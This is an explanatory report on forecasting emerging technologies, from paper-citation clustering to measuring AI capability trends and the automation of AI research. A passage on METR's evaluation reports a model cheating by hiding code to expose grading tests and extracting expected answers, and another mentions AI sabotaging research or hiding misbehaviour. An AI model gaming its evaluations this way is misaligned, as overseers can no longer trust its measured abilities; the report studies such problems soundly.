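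The software was supposed to read this literature in English and Chinese, pick out technical terms that seemed to be emerging, and present evidence for each choice. In his slides for potential bidders, *Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition*, Murdick (2010) asked for indicators based on patterns that change over time. Researchers involved in the programme's text analysis later wrote a script that calculates a family of such indicators for a chosen topic (*An indicator of technical emergence*). In *Explaining Scientific and Technical Emergence Forecasting*, Michaelis, McGuinness and colleagues (2014) developed software to turn the record of how a system reached a forecast into a readable explanation.

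FUSE researchers found it hard to tell whether a forecast had been right. Dewey Murdick, the programme's founding manager, later described the problem with two colleagues in *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research* (Klavans, Boyack and Murdick, 2020). The researchers tried comparing their rankings of groups of documents with expert opinion, and their rankings of technical terms with how often people later used them. Small numbers distorted the growth rates, since a term's use triples when it goes from two papers to six. Information from after the forecast date also leaked into the data used to train the systems.

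They eventually borrowed a standard from weather forecasting. When forecasters warn of a major storm three days ahead, they are right about a third of the time, and they miss about half of the storms that do occur. Suppose there are 100 storms and 150 warnings, of which 50 are correct. The critical success index is

hits / (hits + false alarms + misses) = 50 / (50 + 100 + 50) = 25%

The index excludes calm days that forecasters correctly predicted. Storms are rare, so counting those days would make even someone who never issued a warning look accurate.

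Klavans and colleagues adopted 25% as the standard for forecasting research growth three years ahead, but they don't report an overall score for FUSE. Methods are also hard to compare across studies because researchers use different data and define emergence differently. A contest described in *Measuring tech emergence* avoided part of this problem by giving 13 teams the same task. They had to use ten years of abstracts on synthetic biology to predict the most active topics of the next two years.

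### Forecasting growth across all of science

Klavans and colleagues tested their own method on tens of millions of papers, which they sorted into about 100,000 research communities. Each community is a cluster of papers linked by citations, usually about one problem. They call a community's growth exceptional if its share of all papers rises by at least 8% a year from its previous peak to three years after the forecast. This is a fairly low bar. If science as a whole grows by 2% a year, a community at its peak with 20 papers a year would need about 27 three years later.

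Their formula combines four indicators, each rescaled so that it has an average of zero and a standard deviation of one:

score = 0.292·S + 0.473·P + 0.100·R + 0.113·J

A community has a higher S if its share of papers peaked more recently, and a higher P if its papers are newer. R measures whether its authors have begun to cite more recent work than before, and J depends on the number of papers in 250 leading journals. The communities with the highest scores receive a warning.

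The table gives results for some of the nine fields in the 2014 test, which covered only communities with at least 20 papers that year.

| Field | Communities with exceptional growth | Warnings that were correct | Growing communities caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied physics | 139 | 45.9% | 68.3% |
| Computing | 172 | 42.9% | 64.5% |
| Medicine | 113 | 35.4% | 51.3% |
| Sustainability | 134 | 30.7% | 45.5% |
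| Civics, including law and economics | 155 | 19.7% | 29.7% |

Six of the nine fields met the storm standard. Across all nine, the method's warnings were right about one time in three. Warnings issued at random would have been right about one time in 27, because just under 4% of communities grew exceptionally.

However, the test was easier than a real forecast. Klavans and colleagues chose the four weights using forecasts for 2013 and 2014, so the 2014 results partly test the formula on the same data used to choose its weights. They also set the number of warnings at one and a half times the number of communities that went on to grow exceptionally, which nobody could have known in 2014. When they included communities with fewer than 20 papers, the method fell short of 25% in every year. Some of the smallest communities may be artefacts of the clustering, but others may be new fields, which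 also start small.

Much of the method's success comes from the tendency of growing communities to keep growing. In 2013, 5,397 of the larger communities had just reached their highest share of papers so far. Of these, 967 went on to grow exceptionally, compared with only 210 of the communities that had peaked earlier. Predicting exceptional growth for every community at its peak, using no other indicators, would therefore have scored about 17% on the critical success index. The full formula scored somewhat over 25%, but most of the communities it picked were already growing.

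In computing, eight of its ten strongest warnings for 2014 were correct, including those for software-defined networks and the internet of things. All ten communities were at their peak when it issued the warnings. Its top ten warnings for artificial intelligence in 2018 included convolutional neural networks, which already had 4,238 papers that year. An AI researcher would hardly have needed that warning, but it could have helped an official monitoring every field of science.

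### The Map of Science in use

Murdick moved to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which turned this approach into a public tool. CSET's *Map of Science* (2023) is free and has been online since October 2021. CSET is a university centre, but it hopes to inform government planners, among others.

In *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth*, Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues (2021) explain how they built an early version of the map. They merged four databases, one of them Chinese, and removed duplicates. They then used an algorithm to find clusters of papers that cite each other more often than chance would predict. After deleting clusters with fewer than 50 papers and reassigning their papers, they had 126,915 clusters. The current version, which also connects papers with similar titles and abstracts, has nearly 92,000, according to the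 Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*, published by the CSET team that maintains the map.

The clustering algorithm starts from a random point, so two runs can divide the same papers differently. This greatly affects forecasts for small sets of clusters. Rahkovsky and colleagues applied a version of the four-indicator formula to past data using several random clusterings. The formula's critical success index averaged 17% for all clusters, with a range of 16% to 19%. For AI clusters it averaged 19% but ranged from 8% to 43%, mainly because the clusters changed between runs.

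If the number of warnings roughly equals the number of clusters that grow, a critical success index of 17% means that about 29% of warnings are correct. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Predicting Areas of Extreme Growth with the Map of Science* reports that, in use, only about 10% of the warnings came true. In the data that the team later used to train a replacement, slightly under 9% of clusters grew that fast. If that share also held for the clusters in the original forecasts, the warnings were barely better than random picks.

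The replacement is a neural network that uses 141 features of each cluster, including its age and how many countries collaborate on its papers. The Observatory reports large gains in predictive power, but the developers tested the network on held-out clusters from the same years as the training data, 2015 to 2022. That test shows whether the network can handle unfamiliar clusters, but not whether it will still work when publishing habits change. Its predictions for 2026 to 2028 will be a better test, but nobody can score them fully until 2029.

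The map may also be slow to show an entirely new field. CSET last redrew the clusters in 2025 and now adds each new paper to an existing cluster. A field that began since then would therefore appear as growth in one or more older clusters until CSET redraws the map. CSET also issues no forecast for a cluster with fewer than 20 papers in the previous 12 months.

The Chinese Academy of Sciences works with the data company Clarivate on an annual report called *Research Fronts*. The 2024 edition was their eleventh together. The report groups highly cited papers into fronts when later papers often cite them together. A paper has to become highly cited before it can be part of a front, so this method takes time. The MIT survey's measure of patent centrality involves a similar wait.

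### Experts, signposts and forecasting tournaments

Scanning can also start with experts, who imagine possible disruptions and decide what to watch for. An expert committee of the US National Research Council judged in *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) that existing forecasting methods were generally incapable of predicting extreme scenarios. The committee was concerned with military surprise, and its examples ranged from the English longbow to the atomic bomb. It proposed continuous forecasting that would use signposts, which are events that suggest a particular disruption is becoming more likely.

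A signpost could have improved on a trend in forecasting superconductors. If physicists had decided in advance to watch for any material that superconducted above the temperature limit their theory was thought to set, they would have had a year's warning of the large jump, because the modest record of 1986 broke that limit.

However, a signpost works only if someone thinks of the right event beforehand. Software that scans every field doesn't depend on anyone imagining the disruption, but it can't identify a single unusual result that matters more than a hundred ordinary papers.

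IARPA tried to combine the two approaches in its ForeST programme, which built on FUSE, by using software to suggest where to look and people to judge what was likely to happen. According to IARPA, the programme sought ways to turn indicators from papers and patents into forecasting questions, and to involve more than 10,000 scientists and engineers in writing and resolving them. Its researchers ran SciCast, a public forecasting tournament on science and technology.

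### What a count of papers leaves out

Growth in the number of papers on a subject measures attention, not improvement in the technology. Benson and Magee found only a weak link between the number of patents in a domain and its improvement rate. Attention can also follow funding. Rotolo and colleagues observe that a government will fund nanotechnology as a single field only if it believes it is one, which gives researchers a reason to present varied materials research under that name.

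Papers also appear well after the events that matter. In 2004 researchers discovered a scalable way to make graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. Over the next several years many scientists moved into graphene from related subjects, such as carbon nanotubes. A count of papers would have tracked that migration rather than the discovery that set it off. Klavans and colleagues think their method forecasts best three to four years ahead, partly because publication delays make it unsuitable for warnings less than two years ahead.

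Some results never appear in public. A journal search would have missed the Manhattan Project's secret work. Companies can withhold results too, and in four of the ten AI communities at the top of the 2018 list, the organisation with the most papers was Alphabet or Microsoft. If such a company stopped publishing, its field could appear to slow down even as its research sped up. Work in languages other than English is also harder to track. Rahkovsky and colleagues could match only about half of the non-Chinese references in the Chinese database, compared with about 75% for Web of Science, a large international database. Missing citation links make clusters less distinct and their growth harder to predict.

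Language models can also distort these counts by making papers quicker to write. Measuring each community's share of all papers corrects for this only if output rises by the same proportion in every field. At the 8% threshold, a community's share must grow by about 26% over three years to trigger a warning. If researchers in one field used AI to write 26% more papers while output elsewhere stayed the same, communities in that field could reach the threshold without doing any more research.

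The published tests of these systems measure whether fields grew after being flagged, not whether anyone acted on the warning. In 2020, Klavans and colleagues still hoped that a future system would influence decisions. CSET has since promoted its data for this purpose, for example in *Staying Current with Emerging Technology Trends* (Probasco and Schoeberl, 2024), a brief on using big data to inform planning.

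Rahkovsky and colleagues compared their forecasts with where six large research funders put their money. Of the AI clusters they studied, 26.8% were forecast to grow fast. Among the clusters that the US National Science Foundation supported more heavily than its own median, the share was 35%. The equivalent share for the European Commission was 21.9%. The funders made these choices before the forecasts existed, so the comparison can't show whether a forecast would change them. If a forecast of fast growth did attract funding, its accuracy would be harder to judge, because the extra money would pay for more papers and help the forecast come true.

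## AI capabilities since 2024: a speed-up measured task by task

Papers and patents show where researchers are working, but evaluators can also test AI systems directly with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as maths problems or faulty programs to repair, with a scoring rule. Benchmarks make poor historical records because the best systems soon score so close to the maximum that further progress no longer shows. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, this saturation tends to happen within one to three years. Solar modules have had a single measure, dollars per watt, since 1956, but an observer of AI has to join dozens of short series together.

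### One score from dozens of benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index joins them with a method from Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It resembles the way examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. Each AI model gets an ability θ, and each benchmark gets a difficulty b and a steepness a. The model's predicted score is

σ(a·(θ − b))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. One more unit of ability raises the score to 73%, a second to 88%, a third to 95% and a fourth to 98%. Epoch looks for the abilities, difficulties and steepnesses that best reproduce all the known scores at once.

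A nearly saturated benchmark reveals little because gains at the top of the curve are small. But the index can compare two models that weren't tested on the same benchmark, as long as models released between them were tested on both the older benchmarks and the newer ones. The index drew on nearly 40 benchmarks at launch, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Its scale is fixed by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

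The size of a point on this scale is arbitrary. *General capability*, a forum essay, compares a point to an IQ point, since the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in ability as the step from 115 to 130. This affects whether progress appears to speed up, because stretching one part of the scale can make a straight trend line curve, or the reverse.

### Where the line bends

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* covers 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. Epoch kept the 17 that set a new record and fitted a line with one bend:

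score = c + m·t + d·max(0, t − T)

Epoch modelled the record as rising at one constant rate before a certain date and another after it. It tried 5,000 dates and chose the one that gave the smallest squared errors, 8 April 2024. The fitted slope was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it, a compression factor of 1.85.

A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch compared them using AIC and BIC, two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters. Both favoured the bent line, AIC by about 13.5 to 1 and BIC by 5.7 to 1. Epoch also resampled the data 2,000 times to see how much the results depended on individual models. AIC favoured the bent line in 90% of the resamples and BIC in about 80%.

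| Quantity | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Points a year before the break | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Points a year after the break | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio of the two | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the break | April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

These tests probably overstate the evidence for a bend. Choosing the best of 5,000 dates gives the bent line more freedom to fit the data than a single extra parameter normally would. The criteria also assume that the records scatter independently around a line. If AI progress is closer to a random walk, like progress in the technologies Farmer and Lafond studied, bends will sometimes appear by chance.

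The earlier rate is less reliable than the later one, as it was for computing before 1940. In the 13 months after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the record score rose only from 125.8 to 127.3. That slow period lowers the earlier rate, so part of the apparent speed-up may be the end of a plateau. Scores from before GPT-4 could show whether it is, but several have uncertainty intervals about 20 to 30 points wide.

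The date of the break also fits poorly with Epoch's explanation. Epoch links the speed-up to reasoning models, but OpenAI released the first of these in September 2024, five months after the estimated break. Reasoning models work through a problem in many written steps before they answer. Developers train them heavily with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks repeatedly and the training reinforces whatever led to success.

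The fitting method may explain the mismatch. Epoch AI later fitted separate lines to non-reasoning and reasoning models, and found that the record rose by 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models. The line for reasoning models was already 4.7 points higher in September 2024, and the two lines cross in February 2024 when extended backwards. If the record really jumped, a fit that forces the lines to meet will therefore put the break too early. The 4.7-point gap equals about nine months of progress at the old rate, far below the ten years that AI Impacts requires.

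Someone who had the index at the time could have noticed the change quickly. When OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, the record was about eight points above the line for non-reasoning models, around four times that line's typical error. But one result would not have been enough to tell a jump from a lasting speed-up, and Epoch did not publish the index until late 2025.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the speed-up by hindcasting, as Nagy and colleagues did for Wright's law. It fitted eight kinds of curve, including one that reaches infinity on a finite date, and tested their forecasts six months ahead. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best on three measures: the Capabilities Index, an index of maths benchmarks, and the length of task AI can complete. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

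Several continuously accelerating curves did almost as well, so the data do not show whether the pace rose once or is still rising. The fourth measure, based on a machine-learning test called WeirdML V2, showed no speed-up. The test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in recent training. But there is only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a speed-up.

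### Whether the new pace held

Among public models, the record score in Epoch's data rose at almost the same rate before and after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. It rose by 14.8 points a year from September 2024 until that release, and by 14.9 points a year from then until Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

Improvement in Anthropic's own models may have sped up a second time. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks investigating the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of the index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other choices in the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and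 including every developer's models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

Catching up explains part of the difference. In September 2025 Anthropic's best public model was three points behind the record on Epoch's index, and by June 2026 the company held the record. Anthropic's best score rose by 12.9 points a year between February 2024 and September 2025, then by 22.4 points a year over the next eight months, 1.7 times as fast, while the overall record kept its old pace. That ratio is sensitive to the end date. Anthropic released nothing better in July or August, so extending the second period to the end of August lowers the ratio to 1.3.

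METR also counted models that Anthropic has not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi writes that a single jump in capability at Claude Mythos, a model from spring 2026, could explain the results of the public models without any change in the rate of progress, but he argues that the unreleased models rule this out. Outsiders cannot fully check his claim. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

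### How long a task AI can complete

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, has a natural unit. METR records how long skilled people take to complete each task in a suite, mostly software work, and then gives the same tasks to AI models. Success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, so METR fits a curve of the form

P(success) = σ(β·ln(H / t))

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, and β determines how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the model succeeds half the time, so H is its 50% time horizon. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on them.

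A model with a long 50% horizon can still be unreliable on much shorter tasks. METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of only 1 hour 10 minutes. On the curve implied by those two values, halving the length of a task multiplies the odds of success by only about 1.5, and the model would reach 95% success only on tasks that take a person about five minutes or less.

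The original chart showed the time horizon doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The doubling time depends heavily on the period measured. Epoch reproduces METR's estimates up to November 2025, and the table shows doubling times calculated from the first and last model in each period.

| Period | First and last model | 50% horizon | Doubling time |
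|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2019 to Mar 2023 | GPT-2, GPT-4 | about 2 seconds to 5 minutes | 5.7 months |
| Mar 2023 to Jun 2024 | GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 to 19 minutes | 8.5 months |
| Jun 2024 to Nov 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4.5 | 19 minutes to 4.8 hours | 4.3 months |
| Nov 2019 to Nov 2025 | GPT-2, Claude Opus 4.5 | about 2 seconds to 4.8 hours | 5.7 months |

Progress since mid-2024 has been about twice as fast as in the period just after GPT-4, but only 1.3 times as fast as in the years before that period. This supports the idea that the slow period after GPT-4 makes the speed-up look larger than it was. The estimated doubling time also depends on which model ends the third period. Ending it with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released five days before Claude Opus 4.5, gives a doubling time of 5.4 months.

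By then METR's suite was running out of tasks hard enough for the best models. To estimate a 50% horizon, evaluators need tasks that a model fails about half the time. Once the best models could do most of the longest tasks, a few results and the assumed shape of the curve largely determined the estimate. METR's interval for GPT-5 ran from 1.1 to 4.5 hours. For Claude Opus 4.5, three and a half months later, it ran from 1.8 to 20 hours. Adding longer tasks takes a lot of work, because someone has to do them or at least estimate how long they would take.

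Cheating also made the horizon harder to measure. METR (2026) began to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, but found that the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated runs in which the model cheated. Counting these runs as successes would credit the model with work it hadn't done, while counting them as failures might understate what it could do without cheating. In one task the model hid code in its trial submissions to expose the tests that METR would use to grade it. In another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. It cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software.

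For its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) tested capabilities on just five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Their update added more open-ended tasks and tasks far longer than those in the original suite. They found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, as Newsroom America reports.

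### Differences in level and differences in rate

AI can be worse at one kind of task than another and still be improving just as quickly at both. METR compared time horizons across several fields in July 2025. For tasks that require operating a computer through its screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and maths, but they were growing at a similar rate. If both double every four months, computer use will stay about two years behind. Self-driving was improving more slowly, at around 0.6 doublings a year, so the gap between it and software would keep growing.

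Most comparisons between fields show only how capable AI is, not how fast it is improving. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark of demanding professional work in 11 fields, on which the best model scored 12%. Every model scored zero in law and only one scored above zero in finance, according to *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, from the Turkish technology site Tamindir. Some of the differences reflect company policy, because safety filters lowered the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If cybersecurity, biology and AI alignment were excluded, Astra would move from third place to first.

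These scores cannot show which field is improving fastest, because there is no earlier edition to compare them with. A low score on a new benchmark is also weak evidence of slow progress, since its designers usually look for tasks that current models fail. However, on OpenAI's own test of everyday tasks, such as budgeting and meal planning, scores rose from 49.3% for GPT-5.2 (December 2025) to 80% for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026), according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*.

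Performance varies even within one occupation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, succeed at tasks drawn from its research. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring the training of a model, 35% of those that involved launching it, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

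Judgement seems to be a particular weakness. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff did not consider any of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. Neither task has an answer that a computer can check. Epoch similarly warns that the three measures on which it found faster progress are concentrated in maths and programming. Answers in those subjects can be checked automatically, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, and AI companies have targeted them. Progress in judgement may have sped up less, or not at all, but there is no long series of results from which to calculate a rate.

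Cybersecurity is closer to programming, since an attack either works or fails. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic had said that the model could find such flaws by itself. But disclosures also depend on how hard people look, and the announcement gave organisations a strong reason to look harder.

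### The same model, two scores

A benchmark score also depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages what it remembers. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, with a harness that rival developers could not use. With the benchmark's neutral harness it scored 62.7%, as Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports. Both scores are real, but only the lower one is comparable with older models' results on the neutral harness. Using the higher score would count a 37-point gain from better software as progress in the model.

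A benchmark also becomes less reliable if its questions leak into the data used to train models. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation report largely drafted by language models, describes evidence that this has happened. It recommends private test sets and benchmarks with new questions every month. These would reduce the problem, but changing the questions makes it harder to compare scores over several years. Epoch's index can connect old and new tests if enough models take both.

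### From benchmarks to real work

AI appears less capable when measured on real work. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Even in October, the agents failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, although eight months earlier METR had put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours.

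Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such data contradict forecasts based on METR's chart, and that the gap is growing. He points out that at 80% success, the horizon on OpenAI's real tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than those forecasts implied. He attributes the gap to the tasks in benchmarks, which need clear rules for success and failure and so exclude much of the messiness of ordinary work.

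Whether progress is also slower depends on the level of reliability. Fitting METR's type of curve to OpenAI's figures gives a 50% horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. That is a doubling about every five months, close to the pace on METR's tasks. But the same fit gives an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October, which is hardly any improvement and agrees with Naam. The calculation is crude, because it uses only two groups of tasks and extends the curve to much shorter ones. If it is roughly right, agents became much better at hard tasks but still failed at some easy ones.

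Revenue is another measure of usefulness. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026 up to the time he wrote. But the combined rate could have risen without any company speeding up. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so as Anthropic's share of the total increased, the combined rate moved towards tenfold.

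### What forecasters expected

Forecasters have often underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for AI specialists and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events. Across four questions about AI benchmarks, the superforecasters gave an average probability of about 10% to what eventually happened, and the specialists about 25%. For example, the superforecasters put the chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and the specialists put it at 8.6%. AI did reach that level by 2025. Four questions are a small sample, and because they are all about the same technology, one general underestimate could make all of the answers wrong.

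Long-range forecasts have changed a lot, but nobody can check them yet. Sarma and colleagues cite surveys of AI researchers that Katja Grace of AI Impacts led. Between two surveys a year apart, the median forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. The forecast for the full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, to 2116. The second date is oddly late, since machines that outperformed people at every task could presumably do every job. Sarma and colleagues note that different wordings of the same question can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years, about as much as the first date moved between the surveys.

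More recent forecasts give a mixed result. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by a group of forecasters, describes AI rapidly taking over AI research. Zvi considers METR's findings at Anthropic to be several months ahead of that scenario, while Naam uses OpenAI's data to argue that reality is falling further behind it. Both could be right, because they use different measures. Zvi looks at the pace of improvement at one company, which METR measured mainly on well-specified tasks, and Naam looks at the length of real tasks that AI can complete reliably.

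Sarma and colleagues advise governments not to plan around a single date. They propose triggers for reconsidering policy, such as AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks, and warn that annual reviews would be too slow if progress is rapid. The tasks in METR's original suite were too short to show reliably whether AI had crossed that threshold.

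## Measuring whether AI research itself is speeding up

Sarma and colleagues also propose a trigger based on developments inside AI companies. Governments should drop the assumptions behind their slower scenarios if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. The researchers consider AI's acceleration of AI research the most relevant leading indicator of sudden gains in capability, because better AI systems can help build their successors, which could speed up research further. Solar power has little of this feedback, since a cheaper panel does little to help engineers design the next one.

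The strength of that feedback depends on how quickly the work gets harder. Suppose a company takes 12 months to develop a generation of AI, and each generation lets its researchers work 10% faster than the one before. If every generation requires the same amount of work, the second takes 10.9 months, the third 9.9 and the eleventh 4.6. But if each generation also requires 10% more work than the last, every generation takes 12 months, even though researchers work 2.6 times as fast by the eleventh as they did at the start. The second case is plausible, since drug research became less productive for decades while its tools improved.

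More automation is therefore not the same as faster progress, and an observer has to measure the two separately.

### Fourteen proposed metrics

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) counts any use of AI in the research process as automation, whether the AI proposes ideas, designs and runs experiments or analyses the results. The paper argues that existing data have two large gaps: benchmarks mostly cover software engineering, and there is very little evidence on how automation affects the pace of research or people's ability to oversee it. Ten of its 14 metrics mainly concern how much of the work AI does and how fast the field is moving.

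| Group | Metric | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | AI scores on research tasks | Tests leave out long, ambiguous projects |
| Experiments | AI, people and mixed teams on the same tasks | Results depend on the people's skill |
| Experiments | Computation needed to reach a fixed score | Gains have several causes |
| Surveys | Staff estimates of how much AI helps | People misjudge their own speed |
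| Surveys | AI's part in major decisions | Staff may play it down |
| Operations | How researchers spend their time | Priorities also change |
| Organisation | Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Hiring also follows funding |
| Organisation | Uses of computation | Customer demand also shifts them |
| Organisation | Computation as a share of R&D spending | Bigger training runs also raise it |
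| Organisation | What AI may do without approval | Practice may differ from the rules |

The other four metrics concern whether AI systems sabotage or spoil research, and whether people would catch them.

Companies would have to collect most of these figures themselves, and they might understate automation if they feared regulation. Chan and colleagues want outside organisations to check the figures, and governments to set up confidential reporting for the most sensitive ones, perhaps as industry-wide totals. Most of the metrics would also give little warning, because they record automation that has already happened. Test scores can change earlier, but nobody knows how to use them to forecast real automation.

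### Efficiency, time and money

The yearly gain in compute efficiency comes closest to measuring the pace of research directly. It shows how much less compute (computation) developers need each year to reach a fixed score on a test. If they can match last year's score with half the compute, efficiency has doubled. A speed-up in research would appear as a lasting increase in the rate of improvement. For example, if the compute needed used to fall to a third of the previous year's level and then began falling to a ninth, the compression factor would be two, because ln 9 is twice ln 3.

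However, the cost of scoring 50% on a test could keep falling while the best score anyone can reach stays at 75%. Some inventions also save a larger share of compute in larger training runs. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at one scale and 26 times as efficient with 30 times as much compute. A company that only trained bigger models could therefore appear to be inventing faster.

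A company could estimate its efficiency from models it has already trained, although a precise figure might require extra training runs that serve no other purpose. Leading companies would probably be happy to publish their results but lagging ones would not, which is a reason to report an industry average.

How researchers spend their time would be more direct evidence of automation. Software on their computers would sort their work into categories, such as writing code, designing experiments, instructing an AI system and reviewing its output, and the company would report the average share of time spent on each. A shift from writing code to reviewing it would probably mean that AI had taken over the writing. But someone who spends half the day reviewing AI-written code may be finishing projects in a third of the time, or no sooner than before. The software also can't record thinking away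 from the screen, or how tiring reviewing is. Only the companies could run it, and their staff may object to the surveillance. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside groups write the software, and a common version would make companies easier to compare.

The capital share is the simplest of the metrics to calculate:

100 × compute costs for R&D / total R&D spending

As AI takes over people's work, money should move from salaries to compute, raising compute's share of spending (the capital share). Companies already record both amounts in their accounts, and Chan and colleagues consider the capital share a good candidate for confidential reporting to governments. But it can also rise without more automation. A company that spends $2 billion on compute and $1 billion on everything else has a capital share of 67%. If it buys another $2 billion of compute for a larger training run, the share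 rises to 80%. Reporting what the compute was for would help to distinguish automation from larger training runs, because automation should increase the part that the company's own AI agents use.

Rising salaries could instead lower the capital share as automation advances. Until AI can do all of the research, the people who do the remaining tasks may become more valuable, and companies may pay them more.

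### Whether safety research keeps up

Faster AI research would be less worrying if safety research sped up as much as capabilities research. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies compare the two using AI's scores on typical tasks, contests between AI and people, and staff estimates of how much AI helps. They have no separate metric for the comparison. If AI doubles the speed of capabilities research but makes safety research only 1.5 times as fast, then after two years capabilities researchers will have done four years' work at the old pace, and safety researchers three.

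Chan and colleagues suspect that safety research is harder to speed up because safety is harder to measure, especially if AI systems hide their misbehaviour. An experiment in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* is consistent with this. The company gave a group of AI agents an open safety problem, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Success was measured by how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. AI may speed up safety research much more where progress can be scored.

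Anthropic also publishes how much compute it devotes to safety. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that safety took about 6% of R&D compute in one week of July 2026, and about 12% of the compute for AI-driven R&D. These shares reflect effort rather than progress, and safety research can take a lot of time without using much compute.

Staff surveys would be the easiest way for companies to start, since they would only need to ask safety teams and other teams the same questions. Comparing test scores will have to wait until someone writes more tests of safety research.

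### What the companies report

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an R&D Automation Index, which uses a six-level scale from Epoch AI. At AL0, AI plays no part in a task. At AL3 it "collaborates", doing large chunks of the work under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5 it works without human involvement, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains that this includes finding the problem and putting the solution into use.

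Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. It led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and did none of it fully autonomously.

The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months may reflect only a modest improvement in Claude, because the index counts only work that AI leads, and Claude may have almost been able to lead many of these tasks in February. Whether AI has reached Sarma and colleagues' 50% trigger also depends on the definition used. Anthropic is about halfway there if "substantially automated" means that AI leads the work, and far past it if collaboration is enough.

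Anthropic compiled the index from internal records, including Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries its own risk.

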